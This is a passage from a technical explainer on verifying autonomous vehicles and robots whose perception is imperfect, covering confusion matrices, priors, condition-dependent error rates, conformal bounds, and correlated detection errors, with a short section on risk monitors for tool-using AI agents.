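Only 100 of the 2,980 reports on the quiet street are true, so the classifier's precision there is about 3.4%. On the busy street it would be about 61%.

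The car should still slow down, because the report has raised the probability of a pedestrian from 1% to 3.4%, and a one-in-thirty chance of hitting somebody is reason enough. But the report is not a reliable basis for choosing x_e.

The more dangerous mistake is to trust a report of an empty sidewalk. On the busy street, about 14% of these reports come from sidewalks with a pedestrian. Suppose the hypothetical car takes one image before it sets off, the classifier reports an empty sidewalk, and the image has no other effect on the run. The failure probability is 1% if we use the value for an empty sidewalk, but 6.8% if we average over the three states, weighted by their probabilities given the report. Selecting by report goes wrong exactly when the classifier has missed a pedestrian, because the car then uses the value for an empty sidewalk.

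More images can help. After each one, the car can multiply the probability of every state by the probability of the label in that state, then rescale the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the resulting distribution is the car's belief. Starting from the quiet street's prior, three consecutive reports of a pedestrian raise the probability of a pedestrian to 29%, and five raise it to 82%. These figures assume the errors are independent.

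The belief is a better guide to the true state than the latest label, but it can still differ from that state. Some researchers write requirements in terms of the belief. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) allows statements such as "x is positive with probability above 95%", where the probability comes from the robot's belief. If the belief is too uncertain to satisfy the requirement, the planner adds movements that gather information. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) also attaches probabilities to individual statements, for robots that are unsure of the positions and classes of landmarks.

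A proof that a robot meets such a requirement is about the robot's belief. If the prior or the assumed error rates are wrong, the robot can be 95% confident that the road is clear and be right much less than 95% of the time. Even if the belief is accurate, applying a threshold at each step is weaker than applying it to the whole run. If the risks are independent, a robot that is 95% sure of being safe at each of ten steps may have only a 60% chance of getting through all ten safely.

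### Many possible environments

With three environment states, calculating the average takes three runs of a model checker. But a route past 20 sidewalks, each with three possibilities, has 3²⁰ environment states, or about 3.5 billion.

Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020) developed a method for such cases in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) presents it. A robot moves over a grid in which each cell may have certain properties, such as containing a door, a key or an obstacle. The properties are fixed but unknown to the robot, so it keeps a probability for each property in each cell. Each possible combination of properties across the grid is an environment state with its own satisfaction probability.

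From the robot's point of view, the satisfaction probability is therefore a random quantity. For the hypothetical car on the busy street, it is 0.60 with probability 0.30, 0.95 with probability 0.20, and 0.99 with probability 0.50. Its expected value is 0.865.

Putting the belief directly into the Markov chain gives wrong answers, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain. The randomness in a transition is new at every step, but the unknown contents of a cell stay the same every time the robot returns. In the simplified car example with three chances to stop, suppose there is a pedestrian with probability 1/2 and the sidewalk is otherwise empty. The car passes without stopping with probability (1/3)³ if there is a pedestrian and (4/5)³ if the sidewalk is empty, so the correct average is about 0.275. Mixing the two cases at every step instead treats the pedestrian as appearing or vanishing at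 random before every image. The car then keeps rolling with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 4/5 = 17/30 each time, and passes with probability (17/30)³, or about 0.182.

A correct calculation has to treat each possible environment separately, which takes a lot of computation. For a chain with n states and m uncertain properties per state, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the computation needed for an exact answer as proportional to n × 2^(nm). With 64 cells and one uncertain property per cell, there are 2⁶⁴ possible environments, or about 18 billion billion.

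They therefore estimate the average by sampling. The robot draws N environments at random from its belief, computes the satisfaction probability in each one, and takes the mean. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error:

probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible environments. For 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough to estimate the true average to within 0.05, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

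Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that the estimate converged with about 20 samples in an experiment with 64 cells and two properties. This is encouraging, but with 20 samples the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 0.30, at 95% confidence.

Sampling is also a poor way to find the worst case. On the quiet street, 20 random samples have an 82% chance of containing no pedestrian. The estimated average would still be close, at most 0.0075 too high if every sample were an empty sidewalk. But the samples would miss the value of 0.60, and nothing in the output would show that it exists.

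### Looking again when the risk is high

The robot uses the estimate to decide whether it knows enough to act. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a loop:

1. Take new measurements and update the belief.
2. If the belief has hardly changed, continue with the current plan.
3. Otherwise, find the most probable environment and make the best plan for it.
4. Calculate the plan's risk, which is the difference between its satisfaction probability in the most probable environment and its average over the belief.
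5. If the risk is below a chosen threshold, take a step. If it is above, gather more information first.

For the hypothetical car, the most probable state on both streets is an empty sidewalk, with a value of 0.99. The risk is 0.99 − 0.9825 = 0.0075 on the quiet street and 0.99 − 0.865 = 0.125 on the busy street. With a threshold of 0.05, the car would keep driving on the quiet street and look again on the busy one.

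"Risk" is a slightly misleading name because it measures how much the satisfaction probability depends on what the robot doesn't know, not how likely the robot is to fail. A car that failed half the time in every state would have a risk of zero. The measure also has the same weakness as the average, since it stays tiny on the quiet street despite the 40% failure rate with pedestrians. A designer could fix both problems by adding a minimum satisfaction probability for the average and for each important state that has nonzero probability under the belief.

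To gather information, the robot searches through short sequences of actions, preferring those that reduce its uncertainty about properties relevant to the next stage of the task, keep it at the current stage, and let it return to where it started. In simulations on the 64-cell grid with randomly placed obstacles and target, the robot never completed the task when it planned from its prior alone or used only its most recent measurements. Updating the belief and replanning at every step raised the success rate to 84%, and adding the search for information raised it to 92%.

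A robot can sometimes gather information just by waiting. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, the requirement forbids a robot to leave an area until it is certain enough of its position, and makes it move slowly whenever its uncertainty is high. A car can slow down and take more images as it approaches a sidewalk, though it can't go back and approach again. The extra images help only if the controller remembers earlier labels, such as the controller that stops the car after two "pedestrian" labels out of three.

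### Where the prior comes from

The average and the belief both start from a prior that someone has to supply. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues allow an uninformative prior, which for the car would probably assign a probability of one third to each state. The average is then about 0.847. This is not a lower bound, even though it is below the average on either street. On a street where half of the sidewalks are occupied, the average would be below 0.80.

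A better source is a count of what is on the sidewalks. Random error in the count is a minor problem. If people observe 1,000 approaches and see ten pedestrians, the true share is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 1%, and an error of that size changes the average by less than 0.003. Counting on the wrong streets or at the wrong time of day is far more serious. A developer who uses counts from the quiet street but deploys the car on the busy one will predict failures on 1.75% of approaches and get 13.5%, almost eight times as many.

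A wrong prior can do only limited damage. Bordais and Raskin prove that switching from one prior to another changes the best achievable average by at most the distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The same bound holds for a car with a fixed controller. For the two streets, the distance is (0.29 + 0.11 + 0.40)/2 = 0.40. Multiplying this by the gap between the best and worst conditional values, 0.39, gives a tighter bound of 0.156. The actual change was 0.1175. A wrong prior therefore has little effect on the average of a car that performs almost equally well in every state.

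Developers who can't settle on one prior can use a set of them. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) studies an agent that is unsure which prior to choose and needs a choice that is safe against an adversary who picks from a set. Suppose we know only that between 1% and 10% of the sidewalks have a pedestrian, that 9% have an object, and that the rest are empty. The average is then at least 0.947. This bound is more useful than the minimum of 0.60 and more defensible than 0.9825.

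Analysts can also work without specifying a prior if they can draw environments from the real distribution. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues estimate how often the satisfaction probability in a randomly drawn environment reaches a threshold. If 1,000 independently drawn environments all reach it, then at least 99% of environments do, with about 99.95% confidence. The researchers apply the method to a simulated drone that has to deliver a payload in a windy valley and reach its target safely with probability at least 0.9. With 1,000 samples for each of three assumptions about the wind, the estimated share of conditions in which a suitable flight plan exists was 0.86, 0.78 and 0.75. The drone and the valley were the same each time, so the differences came from the assumed wind. These shares also assume that the drone can choose a plan to suit the conditions, whereas the car uses the same controller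 for every sidewalk.

A fleet's own records provide millions of labels at no extra cost, but these are observed states and include the classifier's errors. On the quiet street, a classifier with CM 1 would report a pedestrian in 19.9% of images, twenty times the true share. A developer can correct for this by solving three linear equations for the prior that would produce the observed frequencies of the three labels. The correction depends on the accuracy of the confusion matrix, and it fails if the classifier makes different errors on those streets than on the test images.

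## Error rates that vary with distance, lighting and other conditions

Setting the environment state to "pedestrian" doesn't specify whether the pedestrian is five metres away or fifty, in sunshine or in rain, in plain view or half hidden by a bus shelter. A classifier that recognises nearly every pedestrian at noon may miss half of them at night. The rate of 10/15 in CM 1 is therefore an average over the pedestrians who happened to be in the test images, not the rate for any particular pedestrian.

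### The mix inside a confusion matrix

Suppose the test images fall into several environment conditions, such as day and night, and let C_e be the confusion matrix for condition e alone. The overall matrix is then

C(i, j) = sum of w(e | j) × C_e(i, j) over all conditions e,

where w(e | j) is the share of test images of true class j that come from condition e. These shares appear nowhere in the Markov chain, but every transition probability depends on them. They act as a prior over conditions, usually one that nobody chose on purpose. The matrix gives the right average error rates for a street with the same mix of conditions, and generally the wrong ones for any other street.

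Lighting can change the error rate substantially. Watson and colleagues divided the images for TaxiNet, the taxiing network, into bright and dark ones, and found that it classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues had measured 70% for heading without this division, which would fit a test set in which about 43% of the images were bright. An airport that used the system only at night should expect it to classify heading correctly about 54% of the time.

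Lighting also changes the kind of error. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified it correctly 964 times in bright light and reported it as on the line but turned to one particular side 44 times. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621. Frequency alone understates the harm of errors that favour one side, because the controller keeps steering the aircraft the same way in response.

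### A separate matrix for each distance

Distance is the easiest condition to add, because the chain already records the car's position. In their 2023 paper, Badithela and colleagues sort the labelled objects in a test set into 10-metre distance bands and compute a confusion matrix for each band. They call the result a distance-parametrized confusion matrix. The only change to the construction of the chain is that the algorithm looks up the probability of a label in the matrix for the band that matches the car's current position. If several objects are in the same band, the algorithm multiplies their individual rates, as if the detector's errors on them were independent.

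The researchers tested YOLOv3, a network that finds and classifies objects in camera images, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving recordings. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and contributes 40 images from the front camera. The network had been trained on different images. Within 10 metres, it found only 31 of 152 pedestrians, or about 20%.

At low speeds, the car's satisfaction probability was about twice as high with the distance-parametrized matrix as with a single matrix for all distances. With a maximum speed of 1, satisfaction probabilities were around 20%, close to the 31/152 we would expect for a car whose success depends on the last label before the stopping cell. The single matrix also includes distant pedestrians, whom a slow car doesn't need to detect yet.

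The paper describes the refined analysis as less conservative, meaning that it gives higher satisfaction probabilities. This is a result for one detector, and the direction could be different for another. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* repeats the exercise with PointPillars, a stronger detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The test set has 6,019 lidar scans. The published counts give these rates:

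| Distance (m) | Pedestrians in test set | Pedestrians recognised | Objects recognised | Objects reported as pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,907 | 63.6% | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| 11–20 | 8,222 | 66.2% | 85.9% | 0.6% |
| 21–30 | 6,887 | 62.3% | 76.8% | 1.6% |
| 31–40 | 5,484 | 60.2% | 69.2% | 2.5% |
| 41–50 | 0 | no data | 61.6% | 0.0% |
| All | 23,500 | 63.3% | 75.7% | 1.2% |

Distance hardly matters for pedestrians up to 40 metres away. The slow car would stop for a pedestrian with probability 0.636 using the matrix for the nearest band and 0.633 using the single matrix. Distance matters more for objects. The slow car would stop needlessly for 0.2% of objects using the matrix for the nearest band, but for 1.2% using the single matrix. A detector's score therefore also depends on the choice of test set. PointPillars recognises 75.7% of all the objects in the table, but it would recognise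 87% if the test set ended at 20 metres.

The row with no pedestrians matters for the fast car from earlier, which starts 56 metres from the sidewalk and has to brake at every step. Each cell of the road in this example is one metre long, and the car would make its first two decisions at 56 and 46 metres. The test set has no pedestrians at those distances. The distance-parametrized matrix is useful here because its missing rates make that gap visible, whereas the single matrix hides it by applying rates measured within 40 metres. According to the single matrix, the detector labels 66.1% of pedestrians as either "pedestrian" or "object", and both labels slow the car at the first nine decisions. Only "pedestrian" helps at the tenth, so the calculated chance of stopping is 0.661⁹ × 0.633, or about 1.5%.

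### Counting what the planner needs to know

If three people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds one of them, an ordinary confusion matrix records one success and two failures. But the car only needs to detect that somebody is there, and one detection is enough for that.

Badithela and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of matrix, the proposition-labeled confusion matrix. Its classes are sets of simple statements, such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an object". To build it, the algorithm does the following for each image and distance band:

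1. Use the annotations to list the statements that are true.
2. Use the detector's output to list the statements that it implies.
3. Add one to the entry for this pair of lists.

Two statements produce four classes: neither, pedestrian only, object only, and both. Because n statements produce 2ⁿ classes, only statements that change what the planner does are worth including. The chain uses the probability of each reported class given the true class, without multiplying rates for individual objects.

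Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 reported "pedestrian only" in 27% of the images where this was true (22 of 81), while it detected 20% of individual pedestrians. The satisfaction probabilities also rose.

However, a higher number is not necessarily more accurate. A lidar sensor detects objects in every direction. If one pedestrian is waiting at the crossing and another is standing behind the car at the same distance, detecting only the one behind still makes "there is a pedestrian" true. The matrix then records a success, although the car has missed the pedestrian at the crossing. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* recognises that these matrices can produce guarantees that are too lenient. To fix this, it divides each distance band into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and compares the true and reported statements for each patch.

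Within 10 metres, most of the apparent gain for PointPillars came from crediting the detector for people in the wrong place, and the correction removes it. The recognition rate at that range is 63.6% for individual pedestrians, 71.7% for "pedestrian only" across a whole band, and 64.6% for "pedestrian only" in a patch. Counting only what matters for planning is still sound, but a pedestrian's location matters for planning, so the statements have to reflect it.

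### Checks on the network's output

An engineer can also separate error rates by signs that a particular output is unreliable, without naming any condition. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, DeepDECS, which applies one or more automatic checks to every output of a classifier. One check tests whether the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. Another tests whether the output would stay the same under any small change to the input.

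The n checks have 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, and DeepDECS computes a separate confusion matrix for the test data that falls under each combination. The checks also run when the system is in use, so the controller can select the matrix that applies to the output it has just received. The guarded version of TaxiNet discarded images that failed its check, whereas DeepDECS keeps them and lets the controller respond to them more cautiously.

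In the main example, a mobile robot has to decide at each waypoint whether to continue or wait, because another moving machine may cross its path. The network reports whether the robot is on a collision course. Using the confidence check alone, 28,843 of 49,000 test inputs passed. The counts give the following shares for each true situation:

| True situation | Passed, correct | Passed, wrong | Failed, correct | Failed, wrong |
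|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 41.0% | 3.2% | 49.6% | 6.3% |
| Not on a collision course | 57.9% | 2.9% | 19.8% | 19.5% |

These shares are the probabilities used in the chain, and each row adds up to one apart from rounding. When the robot is not on a collision course, the network is right 95% of the time if the check passes, but only 50% of the time if it fails. The most dangerous output is a false report that the way is clear. In the test set, 0.7% of reports that the way was clear were wrong when the check passed and 4.0% when it failed, a difference that an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't show because it combines the two cases.

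DeepDECS then searches for controllers that have at least a 0.9 probability of completing the journey without a collision and that make the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. Each controller sets the probability of waiting after each combination of report and check result. In the experiments, the controllers designed with both checks came closest to the results possible with perfect perception, and those designed with no checks were the furthest away.

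Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. The controller can ignore a useless check, and it can do the opposite of what a check suggests if that check is always wrong. The proof assumes that the error rates are known exactly, which would require an unlimited test set. With a finite test set, each new check doubles the number of matrices and leaves fewer examples for each, so a controller can rely on a difference in estimated error rates that is only noise.

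Checks are attractive because they may respond to conditions that nobody has listed. If darkness makes the network less confident, more images fail the check at night, and the controller becomes more cautious without measuring the light. But the error rate among images that pass can also change at night, for instance if the network is confident but wrong about dark clothing. The method assumes that the test set represents the inputs the system will meet in use, so the error rates for images that pass and images that fail both still rest on an unstated assumption about the mix of conditions.

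### Lighting that changes along the way

Watson and colleagues model lighting as an explicit environment condition. An expert lists the conditions and supplies a separate dataset for each, with sensor readings from every state in the model. From each dataset, the researchers compute the probability of every perception output in every state, then build one Markov chain per condition.

A scenario combines a condition with a number of time steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each starting state, the model checker computes the probabilities that the scenario ends in an error and in each of the other states. When two scenarios are joined, the second starts in whichever state the first ended.

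A small example from the paper shows how this works. There are two ordinary states, A and B, and an error state that the system can never leave. These are the probabilities for one scenario:

| Start | Ends in A | Ends in B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the system starts in A and goes through this scenario twice, the probability of an error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The model checker has to analyse each scenario only once, however many times it appears in a sequence. For TaxiNet, this took 80 seconds.

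The aircraft study treats an error as straying more than 8 metres from the centre line or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight ahead with probability at least 0.9, and in the remaining cases it may start wherever the result is worst. The researchers analysed two stretches of 20 steps each:

| Lighting | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
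| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all images | 0.307 |

The single matrix gives an error probability that is ten times the true value for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and a little over half the true value for one that taxis only in the dark. It also assumes that the lighting changes at random before every image, although darkness actually lasts from one image to the next.

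Starting in the dark is also somewhat worse than ending in it, probably because TaxiNet can correct a poor starting position in bright light but not in the dark. When the researchers required only that the aircraft probably start near the centre line, whatever its heading, the gap widened to 0.570 against 0.371.

#### A bound for any order of conditions

These results require the sequence of conditions in advance. For cases where nobody can predict it, Watson and colleagues prove a more general rule. It needs a restriction on the starting distribution, the probabilities of the various starting states, with two properties:

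- If the restriction holds at the start of any listed scenario, it also holds at the end for the runs that have had no error.
- If the restriction holds at the start, the probability of an error during any listed scenario is at most ε.

The probability of an error during k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The rule holds because at least a share 1 − ε of the runs get through each scenario without an error, and those runs always satisfy the restriction for the next scenario. In the small example, suppose the restriction is that neither A nor B has a starting probability above 0.7. The probability of an error is then at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low. For two scenarios, the rule gives a bound of 1 − 0.83² = 0.311, while the true worst case is 0.301.

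For TaxiNet with any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the researchers found a suitable restriction with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.518 for two scenarios and 0.839 for five. The value of 0.551 for two dark stretches doesn't contradict this, because its calculation allowed worse starting positions. If every scenario is bright, ε can be as low as 0.01, and the bound for five is only 0.049. The rule is correct in both cases, but when dark scenarios are included, it mainly shows that the system isn't ready for use.

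The second study simulates a small racing car from the F1Tenth competition, with a network that estimates the car's position from lidar. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straights. The worst-case error probability was 0.338 for four left turns in a row, 0.069 for four right turns, and zero to two decimal places for four straights. For a right turn, two straights and a left turn it was 0.514, higher than for four left turns. The car's position when it enters a left turn seems to matter more than the number of left turns.

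With all three types of track in any order, the smallest ε the search found was 0.74, so the bound is 0.93 for just two segments. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13, and the bound for four segments is 0.43. With only straights, ε is zero, so the bound is zero for any length. A designer could improve perception on left turns or keep the car on tracks without them. The researchers advise against taking the exact probabilities too seriously, because the models are highly simplified. The controller is also always given the segment type, which a real car would have to detect.

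### Bounds on the size of an error

Confusion matrices suit perception components that choose from a list of classes. Some components instead estimate a quantity, such as the car's distance from a wall, and the relevant measure is the largest possible error. A single bound on that error for all situations has the same weakness as a single matrix, because the most difficult situation determines the bound everywhere.

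*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the system's possible states into regions and computes an error bound for each using conformal prediction. This method sorts N past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. A new error from the same source will be at or below that bound with probability at least 1 − α.

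The value recorded for each run is the largest perception error while the system was in the region. The bound therefore covers the whole visit to the region, even if errors within a run depend on each other. For example, suppose three regions equally share a total allowance of 5%, and 1,500 recorded runs all pass through one of them. The bound for that region is the 1,476th smallest of the 1,500 values. The probability that a run breaks a bound in at least one region is at most 5%, the sum of the three shares.

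A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to compute a set containing every state the system could reach if no error exceeds its bound. If this set contains no unsafe state, a new run will be safe with probability at least 95%. An automatic search chooses the boundaries of the regions and can divide the remaining 5% unequally among them, giving difficult regions a larger share and therefore a tighter bound.

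They compared their method with an existing one that lets the bound vary with time instead of state. In both experiments, they recorded 4,000 simulated runs and kept half of them for testing:

| | Bounds by state | Best bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: computing time (hours) | 256 | 48 |
| Racing car: total area of reachable sets (m²) | 2.456 | 2.469 |
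| Racing car: computing time (hours) | 212.5 | 195.5 |

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from an image. Seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller than the time-based method did. With only two regions, the sets were much larger, so a coarse division can be worse than none. For the racing car, the total area was almost the same, but the guaranteed distance from the walls rose from about 20 centimetres to 21. These gains are modest, and in Mountain Car they took five times as much computation.

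The comparison also doesn't test what happens when conditions change after the analysis. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate poor conditions absent from the network's training data, but they did this both in the runs used to compute the bounds and in the test runs. The 95% guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it covers this amount of blur but not, for example, twice as much.

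### The price of more detail

Every division of the data leaves fewer examples in each part. Suppose a developer wants separate rates for five distances, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and ten types of pedestrian, which makes 600 combinations. The 23,500 pedestrians in the PointPillars test would provide about 39 examples for each combination if spread evenly. A recognition rate of 63% measured on 39 examples is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, compared with 0.6 points for the full set. The real uncertainty is larger, because both figures assume independent examples and the same pedestrian appears in many scans. The examples would also be spread very unevenly, with few or none for a child in fog at night.

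The choice is between a precise error rate averaged over many conditions and an imprecise rate for one condition. A confusion matrix doesn't show when the data has been divided too finely, since even a single example gives a rate of 0% or 100%. Conformal prediction does, because its bound becomes infinite when there are too few examples. If a total error probability of 5% is split equally among nine regions, at least 179 recorded runs have to visit a region before its bound is finite.

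Developers need less data if they divide it only where the division affects the result. The slow car's success depends almost entirely on labels from the last few metres, so its developer would learn very little from extra pedestrians at 40 metres. For a faster car, developers could use the same calculation to find which distances matter and collect data there first. If a rate is still uncertain, they can give it a range instead of a single value, as in interval models.

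With separate rates, the unknown environment state is a problem again. The car has access to its distance from the crossing, and DeepDECS has access to the result of each check, but an engineer who analyses a system before its release doesn't know how often it will operate in the dark. As with pedestrians, a safety claim should give a separate value for each condition, because an airport can decide when to use the system from 0.030 and 0.551 but not from 0.307.

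The error rates for each listed condition still average over conditions that aren't listed. TaxiNet's "dark" images may include dusk, wet tarmac and glare from other aircraft's lights, and the matrix for darkness averages over these in whatever proportions they occurred among the images. Watson and colleagues assume that the condition and the state in the model fully determine the probabilities of the perception outputs, and they leave gradual changes, such as nightfall, to future work. Adding "dusk" to the list would help with dusk, but the detector's error rate for a pedestrian in a costume it has never seen would still be missing from the matrices.

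## Whether repeated errors about the same object are independent

The method of Badithela and colleagues multiplies in another factor from the confusion matrix each time the car observes the sidewalk. This is correct only if each label is drawn independently, so that missing a pedestrian once doesn't change the chance of missing the same pedestrian half a second later. A confusion matrix provides no evidence of this independence, because it only counts errors over a set of images. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a popular family of object detectors, notes that most benchmarks for them still use individual images, although many applications run on continuous video.

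Errors are especially unlikely to be independent when the environment is fixed, because the pedestrian has the same coat, pose and lighting in every image. A neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, so a stationary car with a noiseless camera would get the same label every time. Only the car's own movement and small fluctuations in the image can change the label.

### Ten looks at one pedestrian

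Suppose a classifier misses pedestrians in 20% of images, and the car fails only if the classifier misses a pedestrian in all ten images it takes. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten misses is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in ten million.

Now suppose that the 20% is an average over two kinds of pedestrian. One in ten is hard to recognise, perhaps because of dark clothes against a dark wall, and the classifier misses these pedestrians at a rate of 0.92. It misses the rest at a rate of 0.12. The average is still 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.2. Even if the errors about any particular pedestrian are independent, the probability of ten misses is now

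0.1 × 0.92¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.12¹⁰ ≈ 0.043,

which is more than 400,000 times as high.

| Number of looks | All missed, independent errors | All missed, two kinds of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.043 |

Going from five looks to ten makes failure 3,125 times less likely if errors are independent, but only a third less likely if there are two kinds of pedestrian, easy and hard to detect. In the second case, each miss is evidence that the pedestrian is a hard one, so the chance of missing on the next look rises from 0.2 to 0.49 after one miss and to 0.90 after three.

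Real safety arguments depend on runs of misses like this. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the component that remembers objects from one image to the next, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With the rates in our example, the probability of 14 consecutive misses is about 1.6 in ten billion if errors are independent, but 3.1% with the two kinds of object.

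### When persistent errors help

The effect reverses if the requirement is ten correct looks. Independence then gives a success probability of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, while the mixture gives 0.1 × 0.08¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.251. Clustering errors on a few pedestrians makes both all-error runs and error-free runs more common.

The same is true of the cars from earlier sections. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which the classifier draws one label from the matrix CM 1 and repeats it for the whole run.

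| Car and environment state | What success requires | Independent labels | One label per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car, pedestrian | "Pedestrian" at least once in three looks | 0.963 | 0.667 |
| Simplified car, empty sidewalk | No "pedestrian" in three looks | 0.512 | 0.800 |
| Car with maximum speed 1, pedestrian | "Pedestrian" at the last decision | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Car starting at speed 10, pedestrian | The right kind of label at all ten decisions | 0.0895 | 0.667 |

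For the fast car, the calculated value of 0.0895 is therefore too pessimistic if errors persist. Assuming independence can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is.

Persistent errors also make repeated reports weaker evidence of what is on the sidewalk. On the quiet street, five consecutive reports of a pedestrian raised the probability of a pedestrian to 82%, assuming independent errors. If the classifier repeats its first label, the next four reports add no information, and the probability stays at 3.4%.

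### Bounds that allow any dependence

Suppose an engineer knows only that the miss rate is 0.2 at each of ten looks at the same object. The probability of missing all ten can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It is 0.2 if all the misses occur in the same 20% of runs, and it can't be higher because missing all ten includes missing the first. It is 0 if every run has exactly two misses, at random positions. By the same reasoning, the probability of ten correct looks can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

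These ranges are easy to find by hand, but more complicated requirements need an algorithm. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) provides one for agents that call software tools, for example to edit files or send email. A monitor checks each call against a security policy before allowing it, but the policy may depend on facts the monitor can't be sure of, such as whether a file contains personal data.

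Suppose an agent runs a redaction tool twice on the same file to remove sensitive data, and the tool has probability p of missing a phone number. If its errors were independent, it would miss the number both times with probability p². But a tool that misses the number the first time will miss it again, so the probability is still p.

In their main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. Under independence, the risk is

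0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

The worst-case risk is 0.300, which occurs if redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. The two ways of leaking data then never coincide, so their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, add. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this action under the worst-case analysis but allow it under independence.

#### Finding the worst case

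The general method treats the dependence between facts as unknown and searches for the most dangerous possibility:

1. Write the agent's actions as logical rules that connect the facts.
2. Give every combination of true and false facts an unknown probability.
3. Require that combinations that break a rule have probability zero, that each starting fact has its measured probability (or one within its measured range), and that all the probabilities add up to one.
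4. Find the probabilities that make a policy violation most likely.

This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and its answer is exact. But it has one unknown for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n facts, so 30 facts produce more than a billion unknowns.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation, an easier problem with fewer constraints. It keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. They arrange these numbers in a matrix and require it to be positive semidefinite, as any such matrix from a real probability distribution must be. The number of unknowns then grows with n² instead of 2ⁿ. Since every real distribution is still allowed, the relaxation never gives a risk below the true worst case. It can give a higher one, because some of the allowed matrices don't correspond to any distribution.

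#### How well the bounds work

The relaxation was tested on command-line tasks and other tool-use tasks, with randomly generated error rates. The tests excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules so that the exact worst case could be computed for comparison. On the command-line tasks, with a risk limit of 0.2, the relaxation blocked exactly the actions whose worst-case risk was above the limit, taking about 0.2 seconds per task on average. A baseline that assumed independence ranked the actions almost perfectly by risk, but blocked only 60% of those above the limit.

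The 60% figure comes from a test that counts an action as a violation if its worst-case risk is too high, so it doesn't measure how often data would actually leak. Most of the shortfall arose because the baseline drew each error rate at random from its range, while the worst case uses the top of the range. When the baseline also used the top, it blocked 96%.

Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. In one version of the test, sensitive files tended to occur together and redaction failures were independent. With the same limit of 0.2, only 61% of the actions the baseline blocked were violations, compared with 98% of those the relaxation blocked, which could account for the known correlations.

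The main drawback is that the bound can approach 1 over long runs, even when every individual error rate is small. In the car example, if ten looks all have to be correct and the miss rate is 0.2, the worst-case probability of failure reaches 1 after five looks. To get a useful number, an engineer needs to know something about how long errors last.

### How long detection errors last

Some errors about the same object last almost as long as the recording. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in nuScenes and a second collection of driving data, Argoverse 2. In one nuScenes scene, a detector that combines lidar and camera images missed the vehicle directly ahead in 38 frames, which are half a second apart and so cover nearly all of the 20-second recording. In an Argoverse 2 scene, the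 same type of detector missed a vehicle in its lane for about 16 seconds. One system also falsely detected an object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds.

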